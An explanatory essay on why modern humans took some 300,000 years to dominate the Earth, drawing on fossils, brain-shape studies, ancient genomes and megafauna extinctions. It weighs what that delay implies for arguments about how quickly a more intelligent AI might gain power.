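# Why modern humans took so long to dominate the Earth, and what the delay says about the power of intelligence

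## The delay and the argument drawn from it

Anatomically modern humans, people whose skeletons fall within or near the range seen today, first appear in the African fossil record about 300,000 years ago. Farming is about 12,000 years old, cities and writing 5,000 to 6,000, and industry about 250. At 25 years to a generation, about 12,000 generations of modern-looking humans have lived. Farming has existed for roughly the last 480 of them and factories for the last ten.

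The delay is the time between the appearance of anatomically modern humans and their ecological dominance, meaning their ability, over most of the land, to reshape habitats and determine whether other large species survive. Archaeologists have long argued about its causes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now argue about it too, because they disagree over how much power a machine cleverer than people would gain, and how soon.

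Most of the delay falls in the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. The warmer, steadier epoch since then is the Holocene. Farming began close to the boundary between the two, and any explanation of the delay has to address that timing.

### The sapient paradox

The archaeologist Colin Renfrew first formulated the puzzle in 1996, and it is known by his name for it, the sapient paradox. His version concerns culture more than power. He asked why rapid cultural change began only with settled life, so long after modern humans appeared. Renfrew (2001), in *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies*, likened the human body and brain to hardware that has changed little in 40,000 years, and learned patterns of thought and behaviour to software that went on changing. He had been telling academic audiences that nothing very much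 of interest happened in the 30,000 years after *Homo sapiens* reached Europe. Specialists in the period objected, and he conceded that he had exaggerated. In that time people struck blades from stone, carved bone, antler and ivory, wore beads and pendants, buried their dead and fetched flint from farther away. Archaeologists call such traits behavioural modernity and read them as signs of minds like ours. Renfrew still doubted that anything from those years except cave painting would greatly interest a visitor from another planet, who could hardly overlook the pyramids or the cities of the Indus.

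In *Becoming Human*, a lecture to the British Academy, Renfrew (2006) divided the human past into two phases. In the "speciation" phase, genes and culture changed together. By its end, the species had taken its present form in Africa and had tools, fire and, he inferred, speech. In the "tectonic" phase, which he named after the Greek word for carpenter, genes changed little, and culture accounts for the differences between ways of life.

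Renfrew's date for the boundary between the phases varied. The lecture has the tectonic phase begin with the dispersal from Africa, 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. Renfrew (2013), in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, has it begin only 10,000 years ago and asks what took so long, given a genetic basis that was in place 200,000 years ago. The later date makes the delay more puzzling, since the earlier one puts some 40,000 years of hunting and gathering into the same phase as Mesopotamia. The start of the delay has also moved back. In 2001 Renfrew complained of 30,000 quiet years in Europe. The 2013 dates give a delay of about 190,000 years, and fossils 300,000 years old extend it to nearly 290,000, since the date of the first farms has hardly changed.

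Renfrew's own answer was that people had to settle down first. People who stay in one place can own heavy things, and Renfrew thought that handling such things produced ideas that thinking alone would not have, since nobody can conceive of weight without having lifted something. Once people compare objects by heaviness they can develop units of weight, and once they own valuables they can develop ideas of value and property, and eventually money. On this account, settling mattered more than farming. Some hunter-gatherers of north-west America had enough wild food to live in permanent communities, and they developed the kind of social order more usual among farmers. He also pointed out that a useful technique can go unused for centuries. Mesoamericans made wheeled toys but no carts, though he allowed that this may be because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. His account explains well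 why change sped up after people settled, but it does less to explain why nobody settled 100,000 years earlier.

The psychologist Merlin Donald (2009), in *The sapient paradox*, suggested two possible ways to resolve the paradox. The last ice age may have ruled out agriculture until about 12,000 years ago, after which people took it up quickly. Or Renfrew may have underrated earlier inventions, among them boats, navigation, painting and sculpture, and progress may have been gradual until the stock of tools for thinking reached a tipping point. Donald still agreed with Renfrew that change sped up dramatically about 10,000 years ago, and he knew of no evidence for a major change in the brain that could account for it.

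### The comparison with chimpanzees

Returns to intelligence are the extra power over the world that a given increase in intelligence brings. People who believe in steep returns think a modest increase brings a great deal of power, and their standard evidence is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The two species have similar genes and similarly structured brains, but humans are cleverer and now decide whether chimpanzees have a forest to live in. If such a small difference in intelligence gave humans that much power, an AI system that exceeded human intelligence by a similar amount might have as much power over humans as humans have over chimpanzees. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the comparison in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet, which *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* uses as its example.

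That essay grants the comparison some force but objects that it is a sample of one, and that other pairs of animals that differ in intelligence should count too. The step may also have been less small than it seems. The genetic difference looks slight, but the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the two lineages have been separate for some six million years, during which humans acquired language and the habit of teaching. A large reward from tripling the brain is weaker evidence for steep returns than the same reward from a slight change.

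The extra brain may have been for cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. In metalworking, for example, Renfrew thought the smith's skills probably grew out of the potter's, and potters already had the use of fire from much earlier people, so nobody had to think of the whole sequence. *Communication for collaborative computation* reports an emerging consensus that people often do worse than apes on a variety of cognitive tasks but are far superior at learning from others and reading other minds. Other animals have little cumulative culture. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* introduces work by Denton and colleagues, who asked why something so useful is so rare and proposed that several separate barriers stand in its way.

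A sceptic about steep returns to intelligence can argue that a lone human is not much cleverer than a lone ape, and that human power comes from accumulated knowledge. A believer can reply that learning from others is itself a mental ability, and that a modest improvement in it carried one species past barriers that stopped all the others, which is what we would expect if returns were steep. Much of the disagreement is about whether "intelligence" includes the ability to learn from other people. If it does, the comparison with chimpanzees is still substantial evidence for steep returns, but the benefits evidently took a very long time to arrive.

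### The argument from the delay

The writer David Chapman presses that last point in "Fear AI Power", a section of his web-book *Better without AI*. He complains that people who write about AI risk generally assume superintelligence would bring superpowers, and rarely examine which powers or how it would get them. When they do give a reason, he finds, it is often a comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chapman answers that "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". Technologies that added much to human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He credits cultural evolution (change in what people learn from one another, rather than in their genes) and thinks the industrial revolution almost certainly owed nothing to any rise in innate intelligence.

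Set out in steps, the argument that people draw from the delay runs like this:

1. Human brains were modern early.
2. Human power came late.
3. So intelligence was not sufficient for power.
4. So greater intelligence in AI systems need not bring them power quickly.

Chapman does not draw the argument's final conclusion. He concludes that the role of intelligence in the growth of science and technology is mostly unknown, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

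Language, as well as skulls, supports the first premise. Every living human population has full language, including those whose ancestors separated after leaving Africa. Renfrew inferred that the capacity for language existed before they left, and that a child born 60,000 years ago would have differed very little in innate ability from one born today. This is a good argument for modern minds at the time of the dispersal, but the claim that they existed 300,000 years ago needs other evidence. A cautious version of the premise therefore counts only from 60,000 years ago. Even then, about four-fifths of the time from that date to the present had passed before the first farming villages appeared.

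Chapman's wording of the second premise is too strong. By 40,000 years ago people had spread through Asia and Europe and reached Australia, while chimpanzees remained in Africa. It is easier to defend the milder claim that humans had nothing like their present dominance over the Earth until late in their history.

How late humans became dominant also depends on how we measure power. For most of history, people lived in a Malthusian economy, where better technology eventually increased the population rather than living standards. Suppose a valley feeds 100 people and someone invents a fishing net that doubles the food supply. For a while everyone eats well, and more children survive. If the population grows by 1% a year, it reaches 200 after about 70 years, and each person eats only as much as people did before the net. The net would seem to have achieved nothing if we looked only at living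 standards. Thousands of years of invention could likewise have increased only the population.

The third line follows from the two premises. If people had the intelligence but lacked the power for tens of thousands of years, then intelligence was not enough by itself. Renfrew offers a second argument for this conclusion, which does not depend on when the first modern brain appeared. After the dispersal, groups with much the same inborn abilities had very different histories, which suggests that something besides intelligence shaped them. Australians continued to hunt and gather, while Mesopotamians were building cities not long after 4000 BC and Mesoamericans did so independently and much later.

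The fourth line is harder to assess because "need not" is such a weak claim. It only denies a guarantee, and that does follow. But people who find the delay reassuring usually want to say that AI will probably be slow to gain power. That requires a further premise, that AI systems would also lack whatever early humans lacked and would have to wait for it. The dates don't support this premise. If early humans lacked a stock of knowledge, a system trained on humanity's written record starts with one.

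*Limits to Learning* makes a version of the argument that hardly depends on the dates. It draws on Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), a book on how culture made humans what they are. Members of the crow family, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and their relatives, and apes are on very different branches of the tree of life, yet all seem to have reached much the same limit of intelligence. The essay questions whether humans really passed that limit, as they appear to have done. On this view, the question is what culture added to a fairly ordinary clever animal. This version avoids disputes about when brains became modern, but it depends on a large claim about how little one person's unaided mind differs from an ape's.

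### Three conclusions that often run together

The delay best supports the conclusion that intelligence is not sufficient for power. That conclusion implies that something else was needed, but leaves open how hard it was to get.

The delay does not support the separate claim that intelligence is not necessary for power. Showing that would require a case of power without intelligence, and every society that built cities was made up of humans. Renfrew called the presence of the species a necessary condition of complex behaviour and denied only that it was sufficient. The record does support a narrower claim that is easily confused with this one, that people can become far more powerful without becoming innately cleverer. Chapman's remark about the industrial revolution shows that culture can raise power while brains stay the same, but it leaves open what would happen if brains improved, with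 or without an improvement in culture.

The claim that intelligence acts slowly needs the most care, because it depends on what caused the delay. If the Pleistocene climate prevented farming, then much of the delay was waiting, and human intelligence worked fairly quickly once the climate allowed it. Western Asia, China and Central America all developed farming independently in the Holocene, which fits this explanation. If people were instead inventing slowly all along, because there were few of them or because they kept losing what they had learned, then the slowness was real. But these were small bands of mortal primates, and machines would be similarly slow only if the same limits held them back.

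### Where the explanations disagree with the argument

Some explanations conflict with the argument's premises. If the brain went on changing long after the first modern skeletons, the first premise is wrong or at least sets the date too early, and the delay began later than the argument assumes. The second premise fails if hunters had already wiped out much of the megafauna (large land animals, usually those above about 45 kg) before anyone farmed, because the delay would then have ended earlier. Donald's suggestion about boats and painting is also relevant to the second premise, though it concerns invention more than dominance.

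Explanations based on small populations, lost skills and climate challenge the step to AI, not the two premises. They even support the claim that intelligence was not sufficient, since each identifies something else that humans needed. But a shortage of minds in contact with one another is a poor reason to expect slowness from software that its owners can copy, and an ice age is no obstacle to a computer. The argument from hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the size of what is growing, challenges the same step. Such growth looks flat for nearly all its history, so a long, slow beginning is no sign that the next period will also be slow.

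Slow experiments are the one explanation for the delay that would let the argument extend from early humans to AI. Crops take a season to grow, and a bad idea can take years to fail. If that is why people before science discovered things slowly, any mind that had to learn from the world would face the same limit. This applies only to knowledge that requires new trials, not to what people have already found out and written down.

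## When human brains became modern

The claim that human brains became modern early can be about their size, their shape, or what people could do with them. Fossil skulls show only size and shape, and the dates when those became modern are some 200,000 years apart. Archaeologists and geneticists have to use tools, ornaments and DNA to infer what people could do.

### The oldest skulls

In 1960 miners at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco cut into an ancient cave deposit, and a year later a nearly complete human skull was found there by accident. The first researchers to study the site thought the remains were about 40,000 years old and came from an African form of Neanderthal, the extinct humans best known from Europe and western Asia. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) described the remains of at least five people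 from a new excavation, in deposits 315,000 years old, give or take 34,000. The date comes from thermoluminescence, a method that estimates how long ago a stone was last heated by fire.

The faces are almost indistinguishable from those of recent people. They are short and tucked under the braincase, whereas Neanderthal faces are large and jut forward. One face survived only in fragments, but all nine of the team's reconstructions fell within the range of recent humans. The teeth are very large but mostly modern in form, and one child's teeth were developing at close to the modern pace. The braincase, however, is long and low, and its interior shape falls outside the range of people living today. Hublin and colleagues concluded that the face took its modern form early and that evolution over the last 300,000 years mainly changed the braincase.

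The usual starting date for anatomically modern humans therefore depends on faces, jaws and teeth, and on reading "near the range seen today" generously. Hublin and colleagues think any sharp line between modern and earlier members of the species only reflects gaps in the fossil record.

A stricter reading might start with Omo I, a fossil that researchers found in the late 1960s at Omo Kibish in southern Ethiopia. It has a chin and a tall braincase, which most specialists accept as clearly modern. Vidal, Lane and colleagues (2022), in *Age of the oldest known Homo sapiens from eastern Africa*, dated the fossil from a layer of volcanic ash above it. The ash was too fine to date directly, so they matched the chemistry of its glass to deposits from an eruption of the Shala volcano, about 350 km away, and dated crystals from those deposits. The eruption took place about 233,000 years ago, give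 or take 22,000, so Omo I must be older than that. The earlier estimate was 197,000 years. Nobody has established a firm maximum age.

Another skull from Omo Kibish, Omo 2, has a very different braincase. When Hublin and colleagues compared the insides of skulls, Omo 2 fell between two of the Jebel Irhoud specimens. Researchers still don't know whether Omo I and Omo 2 lived at the same time. If they did, people with tall braincases and people with long ones lived in the same area.

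All of this rests on very few fossils, so a single new find could change the dates. Vidal and colleagues count only eight African sites with possible early modern fossils from between about 350,000 and 130,000 years ago. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* cites genetic evidence that the last common ancestor of living people and Neanderthals lived 765,000 to 550,000 years ago. The line that led to living people had therefore been separate from the Neanderthal line for more than 200,000 years by the time of the Jebel Irhoud fossils.

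### Brain size and brain shape

Brains rot, but a growing brain leaves its impression on the inside of the skull. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) used these impressions in *The evolution of modern human brain shape* to find out when brains became round. They CT-scanned fossil skulls, using X-rays to build three-dimensional pictures, and made a digital cast, called an endocast, of each skull's brain cavity. Endocasts are smooth and have few natural landmarks, so they placed hundreds of measuring points at matching positions on each one. Software can then line up the points and scale them to a common size, leaving only differences in shape.

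Neubauer and colleagues compared 20 *Homo sapiens* fossils with 89 present-day skulls. According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), the oldest fossils were up to 315,000 years old, four were between 120,000 and 115,000, and the rest were between 36,000 and 8,000. Brain size was already within today's range 300,000 years ago. Brain shape was closer to the modern form in younger fossils, but only fossils less than about 35,000 years old were as round as present-day skulls. They concluded that the brain reached its present shape between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago.

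The two ends of that range are the ages of the last long skulls and the first fully round ones in the sample. The sample has no skulls from most of the 65,000 years between them, so we can't tell from the range how long the change took. The rounding could have finished 90,000 or 40,000 years ago.

Brain size is weak evidence for modern minds, because Neanderthal brains were also within the modern range. Human power also did not grow along with brain size. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* cites fossil evidence that brains have become smaller in the last 10,000 years, while people took up farming and built cities. The shape of the braincase seems more promising, since it differs between living people and Neanderthals, but it may not reflect the brain at all. Some researchers think the braincase became rounder because the face became smaller and lighter, possibly after a change in diet.

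Neubauer rejects that explanation in *The evolution of modern human brain organization*, his own account of the work, arguing that modern faces and large brains both appeared long before the rounding. Children's skulls give the explanation some support. The brain has almost stopped growing by the time the first permanent molars come through, but the face and the base of the skull grow until adulthood. Among early *Homo sapiens* fossils from Herto in Ethiopia and from Qafzeh and Skhul in Israel, the children's endocasts resemble those of children today, but the adults' do not resemble those of modern adults. We would expect this difference if the growing face altered the adult shape. In that case, the brain may have had its modern form by the time of the Herto fossils, about 160,000 years ago.

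Even if the brain did change shape, its abilities may not have changed. Two regions bulge more in round brains: the parietal lobes, towards the top and back, which combine many kinds of information, and the cerebellum, at the lower rear, which helps to control movement and also plays a part in language and social understanding. Neubauer warns that a region can change shape without changing what it does, and an endocast shows only the brain's outer surface. Fisher and Gunz (2018), in *Frequently asked questions*, make the same point about wiring, because nobody can see which structures changed without fossil brain tissue. Neubauer still thinks the change in shape mattered, because babies are born with rather long brains that become round within a few months around birth, when much of the brain's wiring forms.

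Living people also differ in how round their brains are. In *Imaging genomics reveals genetic architecture of the globular human braincase*, Molz, Eising and colleagues (2024) scored brain scans from nearly 34,000 adults along a line from the average Neanderthal shape to the average shape today. They found 28 regions of the genome with variants that went with a higher score. Of the 22 other traits they checked, only a combined measure of reading and language skills had a significant genetic overlap with roundness, and the genetic correlation was weak, at 0.17. General cognitive performance showed no significant overlap.

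The volunteers all had European ancestry and round brains, so we may learn little from the small differences among them about the change from long brains to round ones. Still, if roundness were closely linked to general intelligence, we would expect some trace of this in a sample this large. On present evidence, the long braincases at Jebel Irhoud are a reason to doubt that the people there had fully modern brains, but they don't show that those people were less intelligent.

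### One late change or many small ones

The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a genetic change about 50,000 years ago altered the brain and made fully modern behaviour possible. Humans had looked modern long before then. If he is right, most of the delay disappears, because for the first 250,000 years human brains were not yet capable of fully modern behaviour. His proposal would also fit the view that small gains in intelligence can bring large gains in power, since a change too slight to show in the skull would have come just before people spread across most of the world.

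A course handout on MIT OpenCourseWare quotes the case for a late date. Before 11,000 years ago everyone lived mainly by hunting and gathering, but only remains less than 40,000 years old routinely suggest the ingenuity, social life and beliefs of hunter-gatherers known from history. The handout also quotes a strict standard for claims of art before 50,000 years ago, which should involve fairly large numbers of highly patterned objects from deep, sealed layers. The standard is strict because a single bead can slip down from a younger layer and natural scratches can look like engraving.

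McBrearty and Brooks (2000), in *The revolution that wasn't*, argued against a sudden change. They reviewed the African evidence for the traits that were supposed to have appeared together 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and found them at sites far apart in place and time. They concluded that people in Africa had gradually developed the set of modern behaviours and later carried it to other continents. According to The Conversation's *The revolution that wasn't*, they placed parts of the supposed revolution in the African Middle Stone Age, between about 280,000 and 50,000 years ago.

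Several finds from the region around the Ethiopian rift fit their view. *Earliest Stone-Tipped Projectiles from the Ethiopian Rift Date to >279,000 Years Ago* reports the oldest of them. Making such a weapon requires planning several steps ahead, because the maker has to shape a point, prepare a shaft and join the two. At Herto, by about 154,000 years ago, someone had carefully stripped the flesh from three human skulls, which suggests a ritual for the dead. The Herto people also used obsidian, a volcanic glass that makes very sharp tools, from as far as 289 km away, so they must have travelled far to get it or obtained it from other groups. By 125,000 years ago people were living on the Red Sea coast of Eritrea.

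The projectiles are more than 150,000 years older than the earliest date Neubauer and colleagues allow for a fully modern brain shape, which is a problem for any theory that ties complex behaviour closely to round brains. A supporter of Klein can reply that making a stone-tipped weapon is very different from painting a cave, and that such scattered finds don't show an established way of life. Some early innovations also later disappeared.

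Much of the disagreement is about the word "routinely". Common, well-preserved ornaments are good evidence that people could make them, but finding only a few is weak evidence that they couldn't. Ten thousand people with modern minds, spread across a continent, would leave far fewer beads than a million, and time would destroy most of them, so the archaeological record can rule out a late start more easily than it can prove one. Requiring large numbers of objects protects against false claims, but the resulting date tends to be when populations grew, even if minds had been the same for much longer.

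#### Where the question came from

Some archaeologists think the puzzle of modern bodies with pre-modern behaviour comes partly from how their predecessors framed it. American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* traces the idea of a revolution to Europe, where tools from the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, differ sharply from earlier ones. Prehistorians began calling this change a revolution in the 1970s, and in the late 1980s, after a Cambridge conference named "The Human Revolution", they began to apply the idea to the whole world. But *Homo sapiens* replaced Neanderthals in Europe at about the same time as the tools changed, so the abrupt change there isn't evidence that the newcomers' brains had just changed.

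The list of modern traits has the same weakness. If researchers draw it up from what Europeans left behind 40,000 years ago, people elsewhere will look late or incomplete whenever they solved their problems differently. Renfrew's comparison between Australia and Mesopotamia applies here too. Nobody would infer from the absence of cities in Australia that Australians had a different kind of mind, and the absence of ivory carvings from Africa 150,000 years ago is no better evidence of one. *The revolution that still isn't* (2023) still leaves open whether modern behaviour ever formed a single package, and whether it was directly connected with changes in the brain.

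Anatomical modernity is hardly better defined than behavioural modernity. Neubauer would drop the term "anatomically modern humans", since even the people of Skhul and Qafzeh, who are generally called modern, did not have fully modern brain shapes. If anatomy and behaviour both changed gradually, there was no point at which the body was fully modern and culture had yet to begin. This weakens the idea that a modern mind sat unused for 290,000 years, but it doesn't remove the delay, because farming came very late in the history of the species however we define modern humans.

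### What the genetic evidence allows

Genetic evidence can help check when human brains became modern without relying on a list of modern traits. All living populations have full language, so any genetic change that made it possible must have reached all of them. The earlier two populations separated, the harder it is for a change that arose after the split to have reached both.

The earliest known split between human populations separated southern Africans from everyone else. Large migrations within Africa over the last 5,000 years have blurred this split in people living today, so Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2025), in *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes*, sequenced DNA from 28 people who lived in what is now South Africa between about 10,200 and 150 years ago. Everyone in the sample who lived more than 1,400 years ago fell outside the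 range of genetic variation in people today. Jakobsson and colleagues estimated that this population separated from others about 310,000 to 240,000 years ago, though the dates depend on assumed mutation rates and generation times. They found no sign of gene flow from elsewhere until about 1,400 years ago.

This is a problem for the idea of a decisive mutation 50,000 years ago. If the mutation arose in eastern Africa, it either reached the south without leaving a visible trace or didn't arrive until the Middle Ages. Such a late arrival is very hard to believe, because southern Africa has some of the earliest evidence of modern behaviour, at least 100,000 years old. Some people there had no detectable outside ancestry until a few centuries ago, and nothing suggests that they lacked modern minds.

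A late shared change is still possible. Genes did flow out of southern Africa, perhaps in pulses that began as early as 70,000 years ago, so a mutation that arose there could have spread north. A very useful variant can also spread through a new population from just a few carriers, and so few migrants might not show up in a comparison of whole genomes. Or separate populations might have evolved in the same direction from variants they had all inherited. Something like this may have happened with brain shape, since round braincases are now the norm everywhere and the fossils suggest that they became round long after the southern Africans separated. The genomes make a single late mutation unlikely, but they don't rule out slower changes that many populations shared.

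The ancient genomes also count against one candidate for a decisive gene. A variant of the gene *TKTL1* had seemed to be present in 99.97% of living people and absent in Neanderthals, and earlier research had linked it to the growth of more neurons in the frontal lobe. But Jakobsson and colleagues found the older version of the gene at a frequency of 27% in their seven most complete ancient genomes. Its frequency is 32% among the Khoe-San, the indigenous peoples of southern Africa today. The newer variant had looked nearly universal because geneticists had sampled too few Africans. It can't be essential to a modern mind, since so many people do without it.

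Jakobsson and colleagues then looked for protein-altering variants that all the humans in their comparison shared and that Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct human group, lacked. The 79 genes with such variants included unusually many for kidney function, which may have helped people conserve water. The brain may still have been evolving. Jakobsson and colleagues acknowledge that the important late changes may have been in DNA that controls when genes are active, which a search for altered proteins would miss.

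#### Evolution since farming began

Natural selection continued after people took up farming. The standard example is the ability to digest milk as an adult, which spread among herding peoples. None of the seven most complete southern African genomes had a variant for it. Geneticists look for such selection by comparing DNA from skeletons of different ages to see whether a variant became more common than chance and migration would explain. Some have applied this method to cognition using polygenic scores, which add up the tiny effects of many variants associated in living people with a trait such as years of schooling. They have reported that these scores rose in western Eurasia during the last 10,000 years.

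A higher score is not the same as greater intelligence. Variants can be associated with longer schooling because of family wealth or social position, and researchers can't fully separate those effects from ability. Scores based on living Europeans also predict less well in other populations, and nobody can test their predictions about a farmer who died 6,000 years ago in a world without schools. When migrants replace an existing population, the average score can change without any selection, and the statistical corrections for this are imperfect.

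Even if the scores measured ability perfectly, a rise that followed the first farms couldn't explain why farming began, and a rise in western Eurasia couldn't explain why people in China and Central America took up farming independently. Recent selection might have affected how quickly some societies changed later, but it does little to explain the preceding tens of thousands of years.

### When the delay could have begun

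Several starting dates fit the evidence, depending on which feature of modern humans we care about. The last column gives the number of years from each date to the first farms, about 12,000 years ago.

| Starting point | Years ago | Years until farming |
|---|---|---|
| Modern face and brain size, at Jebel Irhoud | about 315,000 | about 303,000 |
| Chin and tall braincase, in Omo I | at least 233,000 | at least 221,000 |
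| Round brain shape, earliest date | about 100,000 | about 88,000 |
| Dispersal from Africa, early estimate | about 60,000 | about 48,000 |
| Klein's change in the brain | about 50,000 | about 38,000 |
| Round brain shape, latest date | about 35,000 | about 23,000 |

The latest date is hard to accept as the beginning of modern minds. People were already living in Australia by then, so a change that late would have had to spread between continents or happen separately on each. Klein's date is only a little easier to defend, because southern Africans had already lived apart from other populations for so long. Modern minds more plausibly began no later than the dispersal from Africa, and the early projectiles and the deep genetic split are reasons to think they began much earlier.

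It is uncertain how long before the dispersal from Africa human brains became modern. Nobody can show that the people of Jebel Irhoud could have learned algebra, and their long braincases leave room for doubt. A sceptic about steep returns to intelligence should therefore not rely on the full 300,000 years. The argument works without them, because even the cautious count from the dispersal leaves some 1,900 generations before anyone planted a crop.

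## When humans became ecologically dominant

The length of the delay also depends on when humans became dominant, and so does the argument's second premise, that human power came late. Researchers can date dominance by where people lived, which animals died out, how much land people altered, and what share of the world's mammal biomass is made up of humans and their livestock. These measures give dates from about 70,000 years ago to the twentieth century.

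### Range and habitats

Modern humans left Africa several times. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* lists signs of them in Europe about 210,000 years ago, in south-western Asia about 177,000 years ago and in China 100,000 to 80,000 years ago. These early migrants left little or no trace in the DNA of living people. Everyone outside Africa today gets most of their ancestry from a dispersal about 50,000 years ago.

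In *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025) looked for what had changed by then. They collected 479 dated layers from African archaeological sites, between 120,000 and 14,000 years old, and used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and vegetation around each site when people lived there. Then they compared two statistical models. In one, people always needed the same conditions, so their range changed only when the climate did. In the other, their needs could change over time. Because younger sites survive better than older ones, the team drew 100 random samples with the sites spread evenly over the period. The model with changing needs fitted clearly better in 91 of them.

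About 70,000 years ago, people in Africa began to live in a wider variety of places, including the forests of West and Central Africa and eventually the Sahara. This expansion peaked about 50,000 years ago, when the successful dispersal out of Africa began. A further expansion started about 29,000 years ago and took people into every region and ecosystem in Africa. A model in which only the climate changed did not reproduce this pattern, so a better climate is unlikely to explain it.

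Hallett and colleagues doubt that a single invention or a sudden improvement in thinking caused the expansion, because complex weapons and symbolic objects are older. They suggest that burning vegetation, storing water and eating more kinds of food may have helped. Their data on where people could live begin only 120,000 years ago, so they don't cover the first 180,000 years of the delay. A wider geographic range also doesn't necessarily mean a larger population, since deserts support few people.

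Humans had begun to stand out for the breadth of their range by 70,000 years ago. They were in southern Europe by 46,000 years ago, in high latitudes by 32,000 and in North America by about 16,000, and they were living on every continent except Antarctica before anyone farmed. But a wide range is a weak sign of dominance, since wolves live across much of Eurasia and North America without determining which other large animals survive there.

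### The loss of the large animals

During the Late Pleistocene, about 101 of the world's 150 genera (groups of closely related species) of megafauna went extinct. *Collapse of the mammoth-steppe in central Yukon*, which gives that count, argues that no single cause explains all the losses.

The timing suggests that people contributed to the extinctions. Most of Australia's losses came soon after people arrived, sometime between 72,000 and 44,000 years ago. North America's came about 11,500 to 10,000 years ago, a few thousand years after people arrived there. In South America, which people reached about 15,000 years ago, the extinctions continued into the Holocene.

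In *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change*, Sandom, Faurby and colleagues (2014) counted 177 mammal species weighing at least 10 kg that disappeared from the world, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. South America lost 62 of them, North America 43 and Africa only 18. They mapped the losses across 229 regions, which they grouped by how long the animals there had lived alongside humans of any kind, including extinct species such as Neanderthals.

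In sub-Saharan Africa, where humans evolved, no region lost more than 13% of its large mammals. In Australia and the Americas, where modern humans were the first humans the animals had met, almost every region lost at least 30%, and Uruguay lost 78%. Eurasia, where other kinds of human had lived for a very long time, mostly fell in between. A region's history of contact with humans by itself accounted for 64% of the variation in losses, while the best climate-only model accounted for 20%. When the two were combined, climate mattered only in Eurasia.

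South America and sub-Saharan Africa went through similar changes in climate at the end of the ice age, yet South America lost most of its giant animals and sub-Saharan Africa kept nearly all of them. California lost 21 species of large mammals, 53% of its total, although its climate changed relatively little. The mastodon, an extinct relative of the elephant, disappeared from Florida even though the bald cypress, whose twigs it ate there, still grows in the state.

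There is less independent evidence here than the figure of 229 regions suggests. Sandom and colleagues corrected for similarities between neighbouring regions, but modern humans entered a continent without earlier humans only a few times. Texas and Uruguay, for example, are both part of the same peopling of the Americas. Any other difference between Africa and the Americas could therefore produce part of the pattern.

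#### Evidence from surviving species

In *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) estimated the past populations of 139 large living species from genomes rather than fossils, using one animal from each population they studied. An animal has two copies of its genome, one from each parent. At any point along the genome, the two copies descend from a single ancestral copy, and the number of differences between them shows roughly how long ago that ancestral copy existed. Lines of descent are more likely to meet when a population is small, so if many of them meet in the same period, the population was probably small then.

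Overall, populations fell by about 3% between a million and 50,000 years ago, and have fallen by a further 89% since then. The turning point was 52,000 to 48,000 years ago. The largest species declined most, just as the largest were the most likely to die out.

To test whether climate was the cause, Bergman and colleagues modelled how each species responded to temperature and rainfall between 742,000 and 100,000 years ago, then used the models to predict what should have happened afterwards. The predictions were good until about 75,000 years ago, then got steadily worse, and were worst for the last 25,000 years. The last warm period before the Holocene, between about 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, makes the decline especially hard to explain by climate, because the climate was much like today's but animals were far more numerous. The most accurate of the 32 models the team compared used only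 the date of human arrival.

This is good evidence, but it has limits. The climate models used worldwide averages for temperature and rainfall, so they could miss a severe drought on one continent. Genetic data can also make a population that split into isolated groups look like one that shrank or grew. In the Americas, the downturn began before any known human arrival. Bergman and colleagues explain this either by a cooling climate or by people having arrived earlier than archaeologists think. This study and the one by Sandom and colleagues also share an author, the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning.

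#### The case for climate

The argument that climate caused the extinctions of large animals is strongest in North America, because people arrived and the ice age ended within a few thousand years of each other. In *Population reconstructions for humans and megafauna suggest mixed causes*, Broughton and Weitzel (2018) used the number of radiocarbon dates from each period as a rough measure of human and animal populations. If hunting caused the extinctions, animal populations should fall as human populations rise. They found that hunting seemed to explain the extinctions in three cases and climate in five, and that the causes differed between species and regions.

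Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, object to this way of counting dates because it mixes up real changes in numbers with uncertainty about how old each bone or campfire is. They found that animal numbers followed climate, not human numbers. This is evidence against the idea that a growing population of hunters caused the declines. It is weaker evidence that hunters played no part, because a small, stable population can still kill more animals than are born.

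Suppose a region has 10,000 giant ground sloths, and births exceed natural deaths by 2% a year. A few bands of people who kill 300 sloths a year would shrink the population by 100 in the first year and by more each year after that. If they keep finding 300 a year, the last sloth dies in less than 60 years, without any increase in the number of hunters.

People reached Australia long before the ice age ended, which makes their effects easier to separate from those of climate. Some researchers think the continent's gradual drying had killed off many species before people arrived. But Sandom and colleagues cite a detailed record from the north-east in which large animals declined after people arrived and before the vegetation changed, while the climate was stable. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* (Saltré, Rodríguez-Rey and colleagues, 2016)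 and *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction* (van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues, 2017) also reject climate as the main cause of the extinctions there.

The review *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that wherever modern humans were the first humans to arrive, all well-dated extinctions happened around or after that time. It also notes that people were hunting mammoths in northern Siberia 45,000 years ago. Humans were probably the main cause of the losses worldwide, and climate probably contributed in northern Eurasia and perhaps in North America.

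#### What kind of power extinction shows

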